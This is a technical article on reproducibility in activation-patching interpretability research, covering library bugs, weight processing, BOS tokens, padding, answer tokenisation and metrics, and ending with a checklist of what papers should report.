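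The error in StarCoder2, a code model, was easier to miss. Compatibility mode arranged some attention biases in the wrong shape, which changed log probabilities by 0.032. A researcher working in 16-bit precision could mistake that for rounding error. After the correction, the difference fell to 0.0000005. The same mistake made compatibility mode crash on GLM models.

Even with raw weights, the bridge recomputes attention for many architectures with its own code instead of HuggingFace's. That code used Llama's way of pairing entries for rotary embeddings, which changed the logits of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 by up to 13.6 until the maintainers added the pairing ERNIE uses.

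Another bug left the bridge's wrappers in training mode. If the model's configuration included dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, it stayed active in the recomputed attention. Two runs of the same prompt could then give different logits, so a patch that did nothing could appear to have an effect.

### Corrections in version 2

Results from HookedTransformer also depend on the TransformerLens release. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for Llama 3.1, and the notes for version 2.15.1 list another fix to Llama's rotary embeddings. Version 2.8.1 is dated 26 October 2024 on the package index piwheels (*transformer-lens*), so earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 in TransformerLens may have used a slightly different model from the one Meta released.

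The base sets how fast each pair of entries in a query or key rotates with distance. Over a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, pair $i$ in a head with $d$ entries turns by

$$\Delta \cdot \text{base}^{-2i/d}$$

radians. Suppose the correct base is 500,000 but the code uses 10,000. With $d = 128$, pair 32 should turn by 0.14 radians over 100 tokens, and it turns by 1 radian instead. The error is small between neighbouring tokens and grows with distance, so short test prompts may hide it. Unlike weight processing, this changes the probabilities, so comparing them with HuggingFace's on a long prompt would reveal it.

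### A tuple that became a tensor

Wrapper libraries and hand-written hooks avoid such reimplementation errors, but changes in HuggingFace's code affect them directly. For example, Dumas reports that the return type of Llama and Qwen layers changed in Transformers 4.54. The change fits HuggingFace's effort to make the standard Llama files more readable by cutting them to about 500 lines, which is described in release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.54.0*.

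Consider two hooks on a Llama layer, written for older versions. The first saves the clean state, and the second patches position `p` of a single corrupted prompt:

```python
def save(module, args, output):
    store["clean"] = output[0].clone()

def patch(module, args, output):
    output[0][0, p] = store["clean"][0, p]
```

For a prompt of 17 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, the same expressions mean different things before and after the change.

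| Expression | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | tuple containing a 1 × 17 × 4,096 tensor | 1 × 17 × 4,096 tensor |
| `output[0]` | hidden states of the whole batch, 1 × 17 × 4,096 | hidden states of the first prompt, 17 × 4,096 |
| `output[0][0, p]` | the whole vector at position `p` | one number, entry `p` of the vector at position 0 |

Both hooks make the same mistake, so the shapes match and the script runs. If the two prompts begin with the same token, their states at position 0 are equal at every layer, because a causal model computes them from that token alone. The patch then replaces a number with an equal one, so recovery is 0 at every layer and position. A researcher could easily mistake these zeros for a real null result.

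Scripts that process several prompts at once fail in another way, because `output[0][:, -1]` used to select the last position of every prompt but now selects the last of the 4,096 entries at every position of the first prompt. `output[0][:, -1, :]` is safer because it raises an error when the third dimension is missing.

One line handles both return types:

```python
hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
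```

Dumas recommends nnterp's `layers_output[i]`, which does this for the user. HookedTransformer was not exposed to the change, because it runs its own layers.

Version 5 of Transformers brought a similar change for mixture-of-experts models. The TransformerLens commit notes describe updating the library's tests for router scores in a "compact top-k format". A hook used to receive a score for every expert but now receives scores only for the chosen ones, so if the router chooses four, column 3 no longer refers to expert 3.

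### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many models are trained on text that starts with a special token, usually called BOS (beginning of sequence). TransformerLens adds this token by default when the user passes a string, even for models trained without one. HuggingFace's tokenizers follow each model's convention, and GPT-2's adds nothing. The same sentence therefore often has one more token in TransformerLens than in HuggingFace.

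In the indirect-object prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", the giver's name is at position 10 with BOS and at position 9 without it. A script written for TransformerLens that patches position 10 before layer 0 should give a recovery of exactly 1. On HuggingFace tokens without BOS, the same script patches "gave" instead. The embedding of "gave" is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so recovery is 0.

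The opposite mistake is to patch position 9 when BOS is present. That position holds the comma before the changed name, and its state is identical in both runs, so recovery is again 0, this time at every layer. The TransformerLens reference page says off-by-one position errors usually come from the BOS setting.

Even with the index corrected, the experiments still differ. Without BOS, each token in GPT-2 gets the position vector for one place earlier, so all the activations change. In a model with rotary embeddings, the distances between tokens stay the same, but heads can no longer attend to BOS.

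Losing BOS matters because a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and heads tend to put the unneeded attention on position 0. The reference page gives this as the reason for the default. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on position 0. With BOS at that position, the head copies the same vector in the clean and corrupted runs. Without BOS, if the prompts begin with different names, most of its output comes from the name. Patching position 0 then changes the output of heads that attend there only because nothing else is relevant, as well as heads that use the name.

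The default also varies by model and release. Version 2.9.0 turned BOS off for the Bloom family, according to Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a page that tracks the package. The same Bloom experiment run before and after that update would use different tokens unless the researcher had set the option explicitly.

Adding BOS to a model that has no such token can do more damage. When the maintainers added Qwen2.5-VL, a model for text and images, the library's fallback inserted the end-of-turn marker instead. The 3-billion-parameter version then generated no text until they turned the default off, according to the TransformerLens commit notes. This failure occurred in generation, but a patching experiment on the same tokens would also start from a prompt that the model treats as already finished.

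The bridge's documentation is inconsistent about generation. According to its general notes, `generate` accepts the BOS option, but according to the `generate` entry, the bridge ignores the option and uses the tokenizer's convention. A researcher who generates an answer and then patches the same string in an ordinary forward pass may therefore give the model different inputs in the two steps.

Some tokenizers also add an end marker after the text. For OLMo and Apertus, the bridge removes this marker so that the model continues the text. A script that calls the HuggingFace tokenizer directly keeps the marker, so position −1 is the marker instead of the last word. HookedTransformer also keeps it, so this difference can appear even when a researcher moves between the two TransformerLens classes.

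### Padding

A library can pad the shorter prompts in a batch on either side, and the side determines which positions are safe to use. If one prompt has tokens A to E and another has tokens F to H, the library adds two padding tokens to the second prompt, either before F or after H.

| Padding side | Second prompt | Position 1 | Position −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | F, G, H, pad, pad | G | pad |
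| Left | pad, pad, F, G, H | pad | H |

With right padding, position −1 is a padding token in the shorter prompts of a batch, so the answer can't be read there. Left padding avoids this but shifts those prompts' tokens, so a patch at a fixed position counted from the start can hit the wrong token. The bridge normally follows the tokenizer's padding setting but always pads on the left for batched generation, so the same list of prompts can have two layouts in one session.

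Padding can also misalign the clean and corrupted runs. If the clean prompt runs alone and the corrupted one runs in a left-padded batch with longer prompts, the same word has a different position in each run. The patch then inserts one word's state at another word's position, even if the two prompts have equal length.

Left padding has two further risks with GPT-2. First, the code must number positions from the first real token, or the whole prompt gets the wrong position vectors. Second, GPT-2 has only one special token, which researchers often use for both BOS and padding. A mask that hides every copy of that token also hides BOS, so attention heads lose the token they attend to by default.

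### Choosing the answer token

The logit difference also depends on tokenisation. Most tokenisers treat "John" and " John", with a leading space, as different tokens. After "a bottle of milk to", the model predicts the version with the space. A script that looks up "John" and "Mary" without the space still returns a logit difference, but it compares two tokens that rarely come next in such a sentence.

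With BOS prepended by default, a script that takes the first token of `to_tokens(" John")` gets BOS instead of the name. If it does the same for " Mary", both the right and wrong answers become BOS, so the logit difference is 0 in every run and recovery is 0/0. If the script measures only the right answer's logit, the calculation runs without an error but gives the recovery of the BOS logit. `to_single_token` avoids this and raises an error if the word splits into several tokens.

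nnterp handles split words differently. Its `Prompt` class tracks the first token of each answer, both with and without the start-of-word marker. In Dumas's example, the answers "London" and "Lyon" can give the tokens "_London", "Lon", "_Lyo" and "Ly". This is convenient for comparing models whose tokenizers split words differently. However, "Ly" could also begin "Lydia", so the measured probability includes other words. The result can also differ from TransformerLens's for the same answer, because `to_single_token` returns only one spelling.

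First tokens fail completely when both answers share one. "New York" and "New Jersey" both begin with "New", so their first-token logit difference is always 0. A researcher can score the full answer instead by multiplying the probability of each token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_j P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the right answer has two tokens with the following probabilities.

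| Run | First token | Second token, given the first | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Patched | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Recovery | 0.5 | | −0.06 |

The patch restores half the behaviour when only the first token is scored, but makes the model slightly worse when the full answer is scored, because it damages the prediction of the second token. Full-answer scores are also biased against answers with more tokens, since each additional token multiplies the score by a number below 1. A right answer that splits into three tokens therefore tends to score lower than a wrong answer that is a single token.

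## How large the differences are in published measurements

The direct test of weight processing would be to run one patching experiment on the same model with raw and with processed weights, in float32, and compare the effects. A search of arXiv found no paper that reports this test. The search did not cover notebooks, forum posts or code repositories, so the test may exist there. It would take little compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so zero-ablating each head in both versions takes 288 passes over the prompts.

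Two experiments from earlier sections come close to measuring how much the choice of library changes patching results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries but reported only running times. The PAHQ paper compared precisions but didn't test a model held entirely at 16 bits.

The effects of weight processing are therefore known only from algebra. Researchers have measured in much more detail how much other experimental choices change patching results, and those measurements provide a scale for comparison.

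### Noise and swapped tokens

In the first systematic study, from 2023, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the MLP activations of five adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which agreed with earlier work that had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. When they swapped the subject instead, the peak almost vanished. The factor of two to five mentioned in the first section held for every number of layers they tried restoring together. In GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks.

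They also tested whether patching finds the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for the indirect-object task. They patched each head's output on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table measures effects by the probability of the right name. The classes describe what the heads do. For example, name movers copy the right name to the output.

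| Class of head | Found with swapped names | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but they can have at most four of those in common. When the measure is logit difference, the counts differ for only one class, the duplicate-token heads.

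Noise also made head 10 of layer 0 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removed this head's usual attention pattern, and they suspect that it gives the model inputs unlike any it normally processes. They recommend swapping tokens and measuring the logit difference.

Weight processing can't change the swapped-token results. It could affect the noise results by changing the noise scale, but nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in GPT-2 XL.

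### Faithfulness scores for one circuit

A year later, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined a larger set of choices. A circuit is the part of a model that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what percentage of the model's logit difference remains. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had ablated in quite the same way.

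Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their indirect-object circuit. To measure this, they replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average, at the token positions the circuit specified. Miller and colleagues later varied this procedure.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole components | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
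| Insert corrupted activations instead of averages | lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Most of the published sizes appear only in charts, so the 87% is one of the few exact figures.

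The last row of the table concerns only how the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

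The order of averaging also determines how much a small discrepancy between libraries changes the score. If rounding raises the circuit's second logit difference from 0.5 to 0.55, the first score rises by about one percentage point and the second score by 25.

A test on Pythia 2.8B shows how much the inserted values alone can affect the result. The model had to name an athlete's sport from three possible answers. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component's activation with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they inserted activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport and the inserted activations carried the wrong answer.

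In the last case study, the right circuit is known because a compiler wrote the model's weights from a short program. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under copying from another prompt, which replaces it with an identical value. Three automated methods that copy activations failed to recover the circuit defined by zero ablation, but all three perfectly recovered the one defined by copying.

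Zero ablation removes a constant that copying leaves in place, which explains both the disagreement over this edge and the difference between raw and processed heads. A head that contributes only its constant to the task could therefore be in a zero-ablation circuit with raw weights but not with processed weights.

### Variance in circuit discovery

Since 2025, researchers have also measured how much a discovered circuit changes when they repeat the same procedure on new data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) first reports exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts for the same task was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

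One study drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling its prompts with replacement, and used each new dataset to search for a circuit. It measured overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The study tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

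Changing the method can reduce the overlap much further. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant of edge attribution patching had an overlap of only 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits have nine and six edges and share one of 14 distinct edges. This is weak evidence that good methods disagree, because both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of the prompts. A comparison on another task, predicting a later year, is more worrying because two circuits with error rates of about 20% shared three edges out of 35.

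Rewording the prompts mattered less in this study, with an average overlap of 0.799. Yet *Certified Circuits* (2026) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) both cite it as showing marked changes under paraphrase. An earlier version of the study may have reported a lower overlap.

Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence from subject–verb agreement, a task for which Méloux and colleagues did not test paraphrases. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost no edges, so an average over mixed templates may combine several circuits. Wu and colleagues also propose a scoring method called CEAP. When they drew new samples, CEAP's circuits changed less than those of the leading existing method or about as much.

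Wu and colleagues' third result helps explain some of the extreme scores in the 2024 study, which reached tens of thousands of percent on single prompts. They measure a circuit's error as the distance between its clean–corrupted gap and the full model's, divided by the full model's gap. For one sentence, this error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. Errors this large usually occurred when the full model's gap was close to zero. If that gap is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20, even though the gaps differ by only 0.2. Near-zero gaps explain the outliers better than they explain the spread among ordinary prompts, where the middle half of the scores in the 2024 study spanned up to 50 percentage points.

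KL divergence also caused a numerical problem. Pythia-160M gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero, in float32 and even in float64, which made the divergence infinite. A zero in float64 requires a logit about 745 below the largest one, so ordinary rounding can't be the cause. Computing the divergence from log probabilities would avoid the infinity if the logits are finite.

### Could loading options have changed these results?

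ACDC removes edges one at a time by inserting corrupted activations, and measures KL divergence. Miller and colleagues' library, AutoCircuit, loads TransformerLens models, and their tests on GPT-2 and Pythia insert average or corrupted activations. By the invariance rule, loading raw or processed weights gives the same results in exact arithmetic for ACDC, these tests and edge attribution patching.

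The same is true of CEAP. It follows an activation as the input moves in small steps from corrupted to clean, multiplies each change by the gradient at that point, and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \nabla M(a_k)\cdot(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

The shift and matrix that relate raw to processed activations cancel out of this sum, as they did for attribution patching, so a whole edge gets the same score with either set of weights.

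Results can still differ if the measure changes when every logit shifts by the same amount. For subject–verb agreement, where many answers are right, Wu and colleagues describe a logit difference that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs. A constant added to every logit cancels only if the two lists have the same length. If the singular verbs have logits of 10, 9 and 8 and the plural verbs have 7 and 6, the measure is 27 − 13 = 14. If centring lowers every logit by 5, the measure becomes 12 − 3 = 9. The size of this shift varies between runs, so recovery and edge scores can change too.

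Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by using probabilities for this task. Méloux and colleagues use a logit difference, so their scores could depend on centring if their code adds up the logits in lists of unequal length. Averaging the logits in each list instead would make the measure independent of centring. In the example, the difference between the averages is 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 before centring and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 after.

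Rounding can change a circuit even when the computations are algebraically equivalent. Every method keeps some edges and discards others, so if two edges have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one is kept. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the suggested minimum of 0.8. Two 826-edge circuits that differ in one edge would have an overlap of 0.998. Overlap is therefore a poor way to compare libraries on very small circuits, and comparing the edge scores would be more informative.

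### How much library effects matter

The choice of library seems to matter little. When a patch copies activations and the metric is a logit difference between two tokens, weight processing changes the result only by rounding error, whereas corrupting prompts with swapped tokens instead of noise nearly removed a peak. Researchers testing whether a patching result is robust would usually learn more by changing the prompts, the corruption method or the sentence template than by changing the library.

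Much of the variation between datasets disappears when two researchers use the same prompts. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, its average over 100 independent prompts is uncertain by about 5%. Two libraries that run the same 100 prompts share that sampling error, so it can't explain a disagreement between them. A 3% difference, which would be unremarkable between two samples of prompts, would therefore need another explanation. Adding prompts wouldn't remove the difference if it came from a constant that one library assigns to a head and the other to a bias.

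The comparison with method choices also leaves out the experiments where weight processing matters most. None of the studies above measures zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 with both processed and unprocessed weights, and the algebra sets no general limit on how much the results can differ. Errors in a library can have even larger effects, as when compatibility mode reduced Trinity-Nano-Preview's performance to little better than guessing.

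The other reason to take library effects seriously is that readers often can't tell which version of a model a paper used. Papers usually describe how they corrupted their prompts, so readers can allow for that choice. But the call that loads the model may appear only in the code, which may not be public.

Some papers do describe their processing. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) both describe the folding and centring in an appendix, and the latter also provides code and fixed random seeds. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the exact TransformerLens version, 2.16.1, and lists its four defaults. All three analyse the weights themselves, where the effect of processing is hard to overlook. Researchers who run patching experiments have less reason to think of it, though three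 examples are too few to establish how common it is to report processing in either kind of paper.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) is ambiguous about whether it used processed or raw weights. It explains how TransformerLens folds and centres the weights, but also states that the models' parameters were not changed from those on HuggingFace, which may mean only that the models were not trained further. The ambiguity does not matter for the paper's main interventions, removing and swapping whole layers, because a processed layer computes the same update as the raw one apart from its mean. It matters more where the paper multiplies the MLP's output weights by the unembedding, since both matrices differ between the two versions.

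Papers can also leave numerical precision unclear. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) patched OLMo 2 models with NNsight to study how they represent instructions. They report that they set NNsight's options for deterministic behaviour and used "non-quantized" models. The term "non-quantized" rules out compressed formats such as 8-bit integers, but the format could have been float32, float16 or bfloat16.

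Their main measure is the reciprocal rank of the correct token, which is 1 if the token is the most likely, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Adding a constant to all logits leaves it unchanged, but rounding can change it abruptly. If the correct token swaps places between ranks 1 and 2, the measure changes by 0.5, while a swap between ranks 50 and 51 changes it by only 0.0004. In an average over 100 prompts, one swap at the top changes the result by 0.005. That is negligible beside a large patching effect, but several such swaps could reorder layers with similar scores.

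Whether the library matters depends largely on the experimental method. Researchers can ignore weight processing if they replace heads with their averages and measure the logit difference between two names, but not if they zero the heads. The library version now matters more for those who zero heads. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, the TransformerLens maintainers removed HookedTransformer as planned in version 4.0.0, in September 2026, so a script that relied on its defaults no longer runs unchanged on the current release.

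## Tracing a disagreement and reporting a result

When two researchers follow the same description of an experiment but get different numbers, they can save work by checking the possible causes in a fixed order. Each check below relies on the ones before it, so the first failed check shows where to look. Both researchers should start in float32, with one prompt at a time and the same attention kernel, and return to their own settings only at the end.

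1. The token ids, attention masks and position numbers match. If they don't, the two models are reading different inputs.
2. The log probabilities of the unpatched runs match. If they don't, the models compute different functions, because of a different checkpoint, a faulty reimplementation or faulty weight processing.
3. The activations match at each hook point once the researcher has undone the known shift or scaling. If they don't, the hooks are in different places, or a component is wrong in a way that barely affects the output.
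4. Patching a run's activation into the same run changes nothing. If it does, the script reads the state in one place and writes it in another, or the hook has a side effect.
5. Replacing the whole residual stream at any layer with the clean run's gives a recovery of 1. If it doesn't, the patch reaches only part of the model or none of it.
6. The metric, the ablation value and the number format match. If the first five checks pass, the cause is usually one of these.

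### Carrying out the checks

The second check should use prompts as long as those in the experiment, because some errors grow with distance. It should also compare the model with the original rather than with an absolute standard. When the maintainers of TransformerLens added the translation model M2M100, it scored only 38.6 on their benchmark of generated text, even though it generated the same tokens as HuggingFace's version. The score was low because the benchmark had left out the token that specifies the target language.

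The third check requires knowing what each hook reads. Marian and M2M100 are both translation models that multiply their token embeddings by $\sqrt d$, but the bridge's embedding hook reads the vector before this scaling in Marian and after it in M2M100. Comparing the change between two prompts removes an unknown constant shift. For example, a head whose values on the two prompts are 6 and 8 in the raw model and 1 and 3 in the processed one changes by 2 in both. This comparison can't reveal a wrong constant, so anyone who plans to zero-ablate the head should also compare the values directly.

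An error in one layer carries over to all later ones, so only the first mismatch is informative. To test a later component separately, the researcher can give it the same input in both libraries and compare its outputs.

The fourth check would catch a misaligned source state like the one suspected in Marín's experiment. In the three-block toy model from that discussion, patching the clean run with its own state from one block too late gives 5.06 instead of 3.375, so the error is visible without a corrupted prompt. The test should pass only if the difference between the patched and unpatched outputs is below a tolerance, so that a NaN result fails.

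A patch that does nothing also passes the fourth check, and so does one that reads and writes the same wrong entry. The fifth check covers both cases, and the value it returns helps identify the fault.

| Recovery after full replacement | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | the hook never ran, or it replaced values with equal ones |
| Between 0 and 1 | the patch missed some positions |
| Above 1 at every layer | the source state comes from a later layer |
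| Undefined or enormous | the clean and corrupted outputs are almost equal |

The fifth check requires prompts of equal length. In translation models such as Marian, it is expected to fail if the researcher replaces only the decoder's stream, because the decoder also reads the encoder's output.

To test the metric, the two researchers can exchange saved logits and check whether their scripts give the same number. They can also convert one version's ablation value into the other's. In the two-headed layer used earlier, setting the first processed head to −5 gives −5 + 2 + 6.5 = 3.5, the same output as zeroing it with raw weights. Finally, they can restore their original number format, kernel and batch size one at a time, and any difference that appears only at this stage is numerical.

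### Separating hook faults from weight faults

TransformerLens's test suite includes several versions of the same model, which researchers can also load themselves. According to TransformerLens's compatibility mode guide, the bridge comes in three variants: raw, processed, and raw with the old hook names. Two HookedTransformers, one with processing and one without, serve as references. Running the same experiment on the three bridge variants in the order below narrows down the fault.

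| First variant that goes wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Raw bridge | the bridge's forward pass or the model's adapter |
| Old hook names, raw weights | the old names, or the hook set-up in compatibility mode |
| Processed weights | weight processing |

VaultGemma's shifted logits appeared at the second step, before any weights had changed, and Trinity-Nano-Preview's high loss appeared at the third. A different result at the third step isn't always a fault, since zero-ablating a head should give a different result after processing. Correct processing leaves the unpatched model's log probabilities unchanged, so comparing them before and after processing shows whether there is a fault.

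Each variant needs its own copy of the model, because compatibility mode changes the weights in place and can't restore them. If a script stores a bridge as `raw`, assigns `processed = raw`, and then turns on compatibility mode, both names refer to the same processed model, so every comparison between them shows perfect agreement.

The guide also warns against turning the mode on twice, because the second call repeats the centring. Re-running a notebook cell is an easy way to make this mistake. In exact arithmetic, repeating the centring would be harmless because the mean is already zero, so any damage would have to come from rounding or another processing step.

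### What nnterp tests on loading

nnterp automates part of this. Besides the three tests described in the first section, it checks that causality still holds when it skips layers. Since nnterp runs HuggingFace's own code, the second check in the list is close to automatic, and these tests concern whether its names and hooks are right.

Dumas warns that the tests may miss subtle bugs in the attention hooks or in identifying modules. Gemma 2's attention output has the same shape before and after its extra normalisation, so a shape test can't distinguish the two places. Attention weights sum to 1 even if they belong to the wrong head, and an intervention in the wrong layer still changes the output. Access to attention weights also depends on the name of a variable inside HuggingFace's code, which a new release can change. Researchers can run the full test suite on their own machines with `python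 -m nnterp run_tests`, and should rerun it after each update.

### A rotary fault in DeepSeek-style attention

While adding GLM-4.7-Flash to TransformerLens, the library's maintainers found a fault that shows code can pass its tests and still be wrong. GLM-4.7-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model whose attention compresses keys and values as DeepSeek's does. According to the notes on pull request 1542, the existing attention code read a setting called `rope_interleave` but never applied it.

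The setting determines which entries of a query or key rotate together. In a vector of four entries, the interleaved version rotates the first with the second and the third with the fourth, while the other version rotates the first with the third and the second with the fourth. For a query (1, 0, 0, 0) and a key (0, 1, 0, 0) far enough apart that the first pair turns by 1 radian, the interleaved score is sin(1), or 0.84, and the other score is 0. The two versions always give the same score when the query and key are at the same position.

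On models that use interleaving, the fault changed the attention component's output by up to about 0.005. DeepSeek V3 interleaves by default and shares the code. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.deepseek_v3` module also covers R1. Yet according to the notes, the DeepSeek test suites "pass unchanged" after the correction. They presumably passed before it too, in which case they could not detect the fault.

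The notes don't give the full model's logits before the correction, so we can't tell whether comparing outputs would have revealed the fault. They place DeepSeek V3's error on its "component-testing path", which may mean that ordinary runs were correct. But according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*, the component recomputes attention step by step, so a fault there could also affect ordinary runs.

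One way a comparison of outputs can miss such an error is if the test model has random weights, like the tiny version of GLM-4.7-Flash that the maintainers used. Its attention scores are usually close to zero, so wrong scores barely change the output. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and the second score is 0. If the error changes the first score from nearly 0 to 0, the head's output changes only from about 0.5 to exactly 0.5.

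| Model | Correct first score | Correct output | Faulty output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Trained | 4 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.482 |

An error of 0.005 in a tiny random model therefore says little about its size in a trained one.

The second way is a loose tolerance. In float32, an error of 0.005 is about 40,000 times the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1, so rounding can't explain it. In bfloat16 that gap is about 0.008, so a test at that precision would need a tolerance loose enough to accept the error.

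In the same pull request's tests for another model, FalconMamba, the maintainers hid a setting that the model needs and confirmed that the mismatch with HuggingFace rose from about 0.0000002 to over 0.001. Doing the same with `rope_interleave` would have shown whether the DeepSeek suites could detect the fault.

### What a paper should report

Each item in this list can change a result by itself.

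| Item | What to give | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | repository name and commit | every result, if the weights or code change |
| Library versions | hooking library, Transformers, PyTorch | Llama 3.1 results, through the rotary base |
| Loading call | the full call, with all flags | zero ablation of heads, single logits |
| Hook point | full name, and which side of any normalisation, projection or rotation | steering and partial patches |
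| Positions | indices, and whether they count BOS | which word the patch replaces |
| Token ids | for the prompts and both answers | every activation, and the logit difference |
| Source or ablation value | the run or dataset it comes from, and the weights used | which heads or edges appear to matter |
| Metric | the formula, the order of averaging, the clean and corrupted values | a circuit's score, such as 85% or 288% |
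| Number formats | for loading, processing and running the model | small recoveries |
| Attention kernel | eager or fused, in baseline and patched runs | small recoveries, generated text |
| Batching | batch size and padding side | positions, generated text |
| Noise floor | spread of the unpatched measure across set-ups | whether a small effect is real |

The revision matters most for models that keep their code in the same repository as their weights, such as LG's EXAONE family. The TransformerLens maintainers wanted a small copy of EXAONE for testing, but the only one available contained outdated code.

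A hook's name does not always identify its place in the model. In the TransformerLens bridge, `hook_q` holds the query before rotation for most rotary models, but after rotation in DeepSeek-style attention. A function in the bridge's source code lists each old name with its new one, such as `blocks.0.hook_q` and `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`, so a paper can easily give both.

### A specimen methods paragraph

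The paragraph below describes a head-by-head version of the experiment from the first section. The revision, software versions, hardware and test results are invented.

> We loaded GPT-2 small (`openai-community/gpt2`, revision a1b2c3d) using TransformerBridge ...

Most of this could go in an appendix. Papers are most likely to omit the sentence on zero ablation, and without it readers can't tell which of two experiments produced the numbers.

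### Two appendices from 2026

Two recent papers have appendices explaining how to reproduce their patching experiments. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) studies how well Qwen3 models follow checkable instructions, such as using no commas, with and without writing out their reasoning before the answer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score an answer with a single number and guide the training of other models.

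| Item | Senthil Kumar | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | no | release name, no commit |
| Library versions | no | Transformers 4.46.x, PyTorch 2.5.x |
| Hook point | module, after projection | attention or MLP output |
| Positions | all, up to the shorter prompt | all, up to the shorter text; lengths not given |
| Metric | passes the instruction checker | change in reward |
| Number format | bfloat16 | bfloat16 |
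| Attention kernel | no | no |
| Batch size | 1 for patching, otherwise not given | no |
| Noise floor, self-patch | no | no |

Senthil Kumar studied 215 cases in which a model followed an instruction in one mode and broke it in the other. In each case, he copied the prompt's activations from the passing mode into the failing mode, one layer and component at a time, then had the model write a new answer. Depending on model size, patches repaired 32–58% of failures on instructions about exact form and 14–40% on instructions that require planning. He takes this as a sign that the information needed for exact form can more often be recovered from the prompt's activations.

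The appendix undermines that conclusion. It shows the prompts for both modes, which are identical except that the mode without reasoning adds an empty reasoning block at the end. The patch covers positions up to the end of the shorter prompt, which is exactly the part the two prompts share. A causal model computes the states at those positions from the same tokens in both modes, so each patch replaces a state with an equal one, apart from rounding, and should repair nothing.

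The repaired answers therefore need another explanation. Rounding may be one cause, because the models ran in bfloat16 and wrote up to 4,096 tokens, enough for a tiny numerical difference to change the text. The original failures may also come from runs with a different batch size or kernel. The results fit this kind of explanation. For planning instructions in the 4-billion-parameter model, attention, MLP and residual-stream patches each repaired 40.0% of failures. When at least one attention or MLP patch repaired a case, more than three quarters of those patches did on average, which would happen if those answers tended to pass whenever the script regenerated them.

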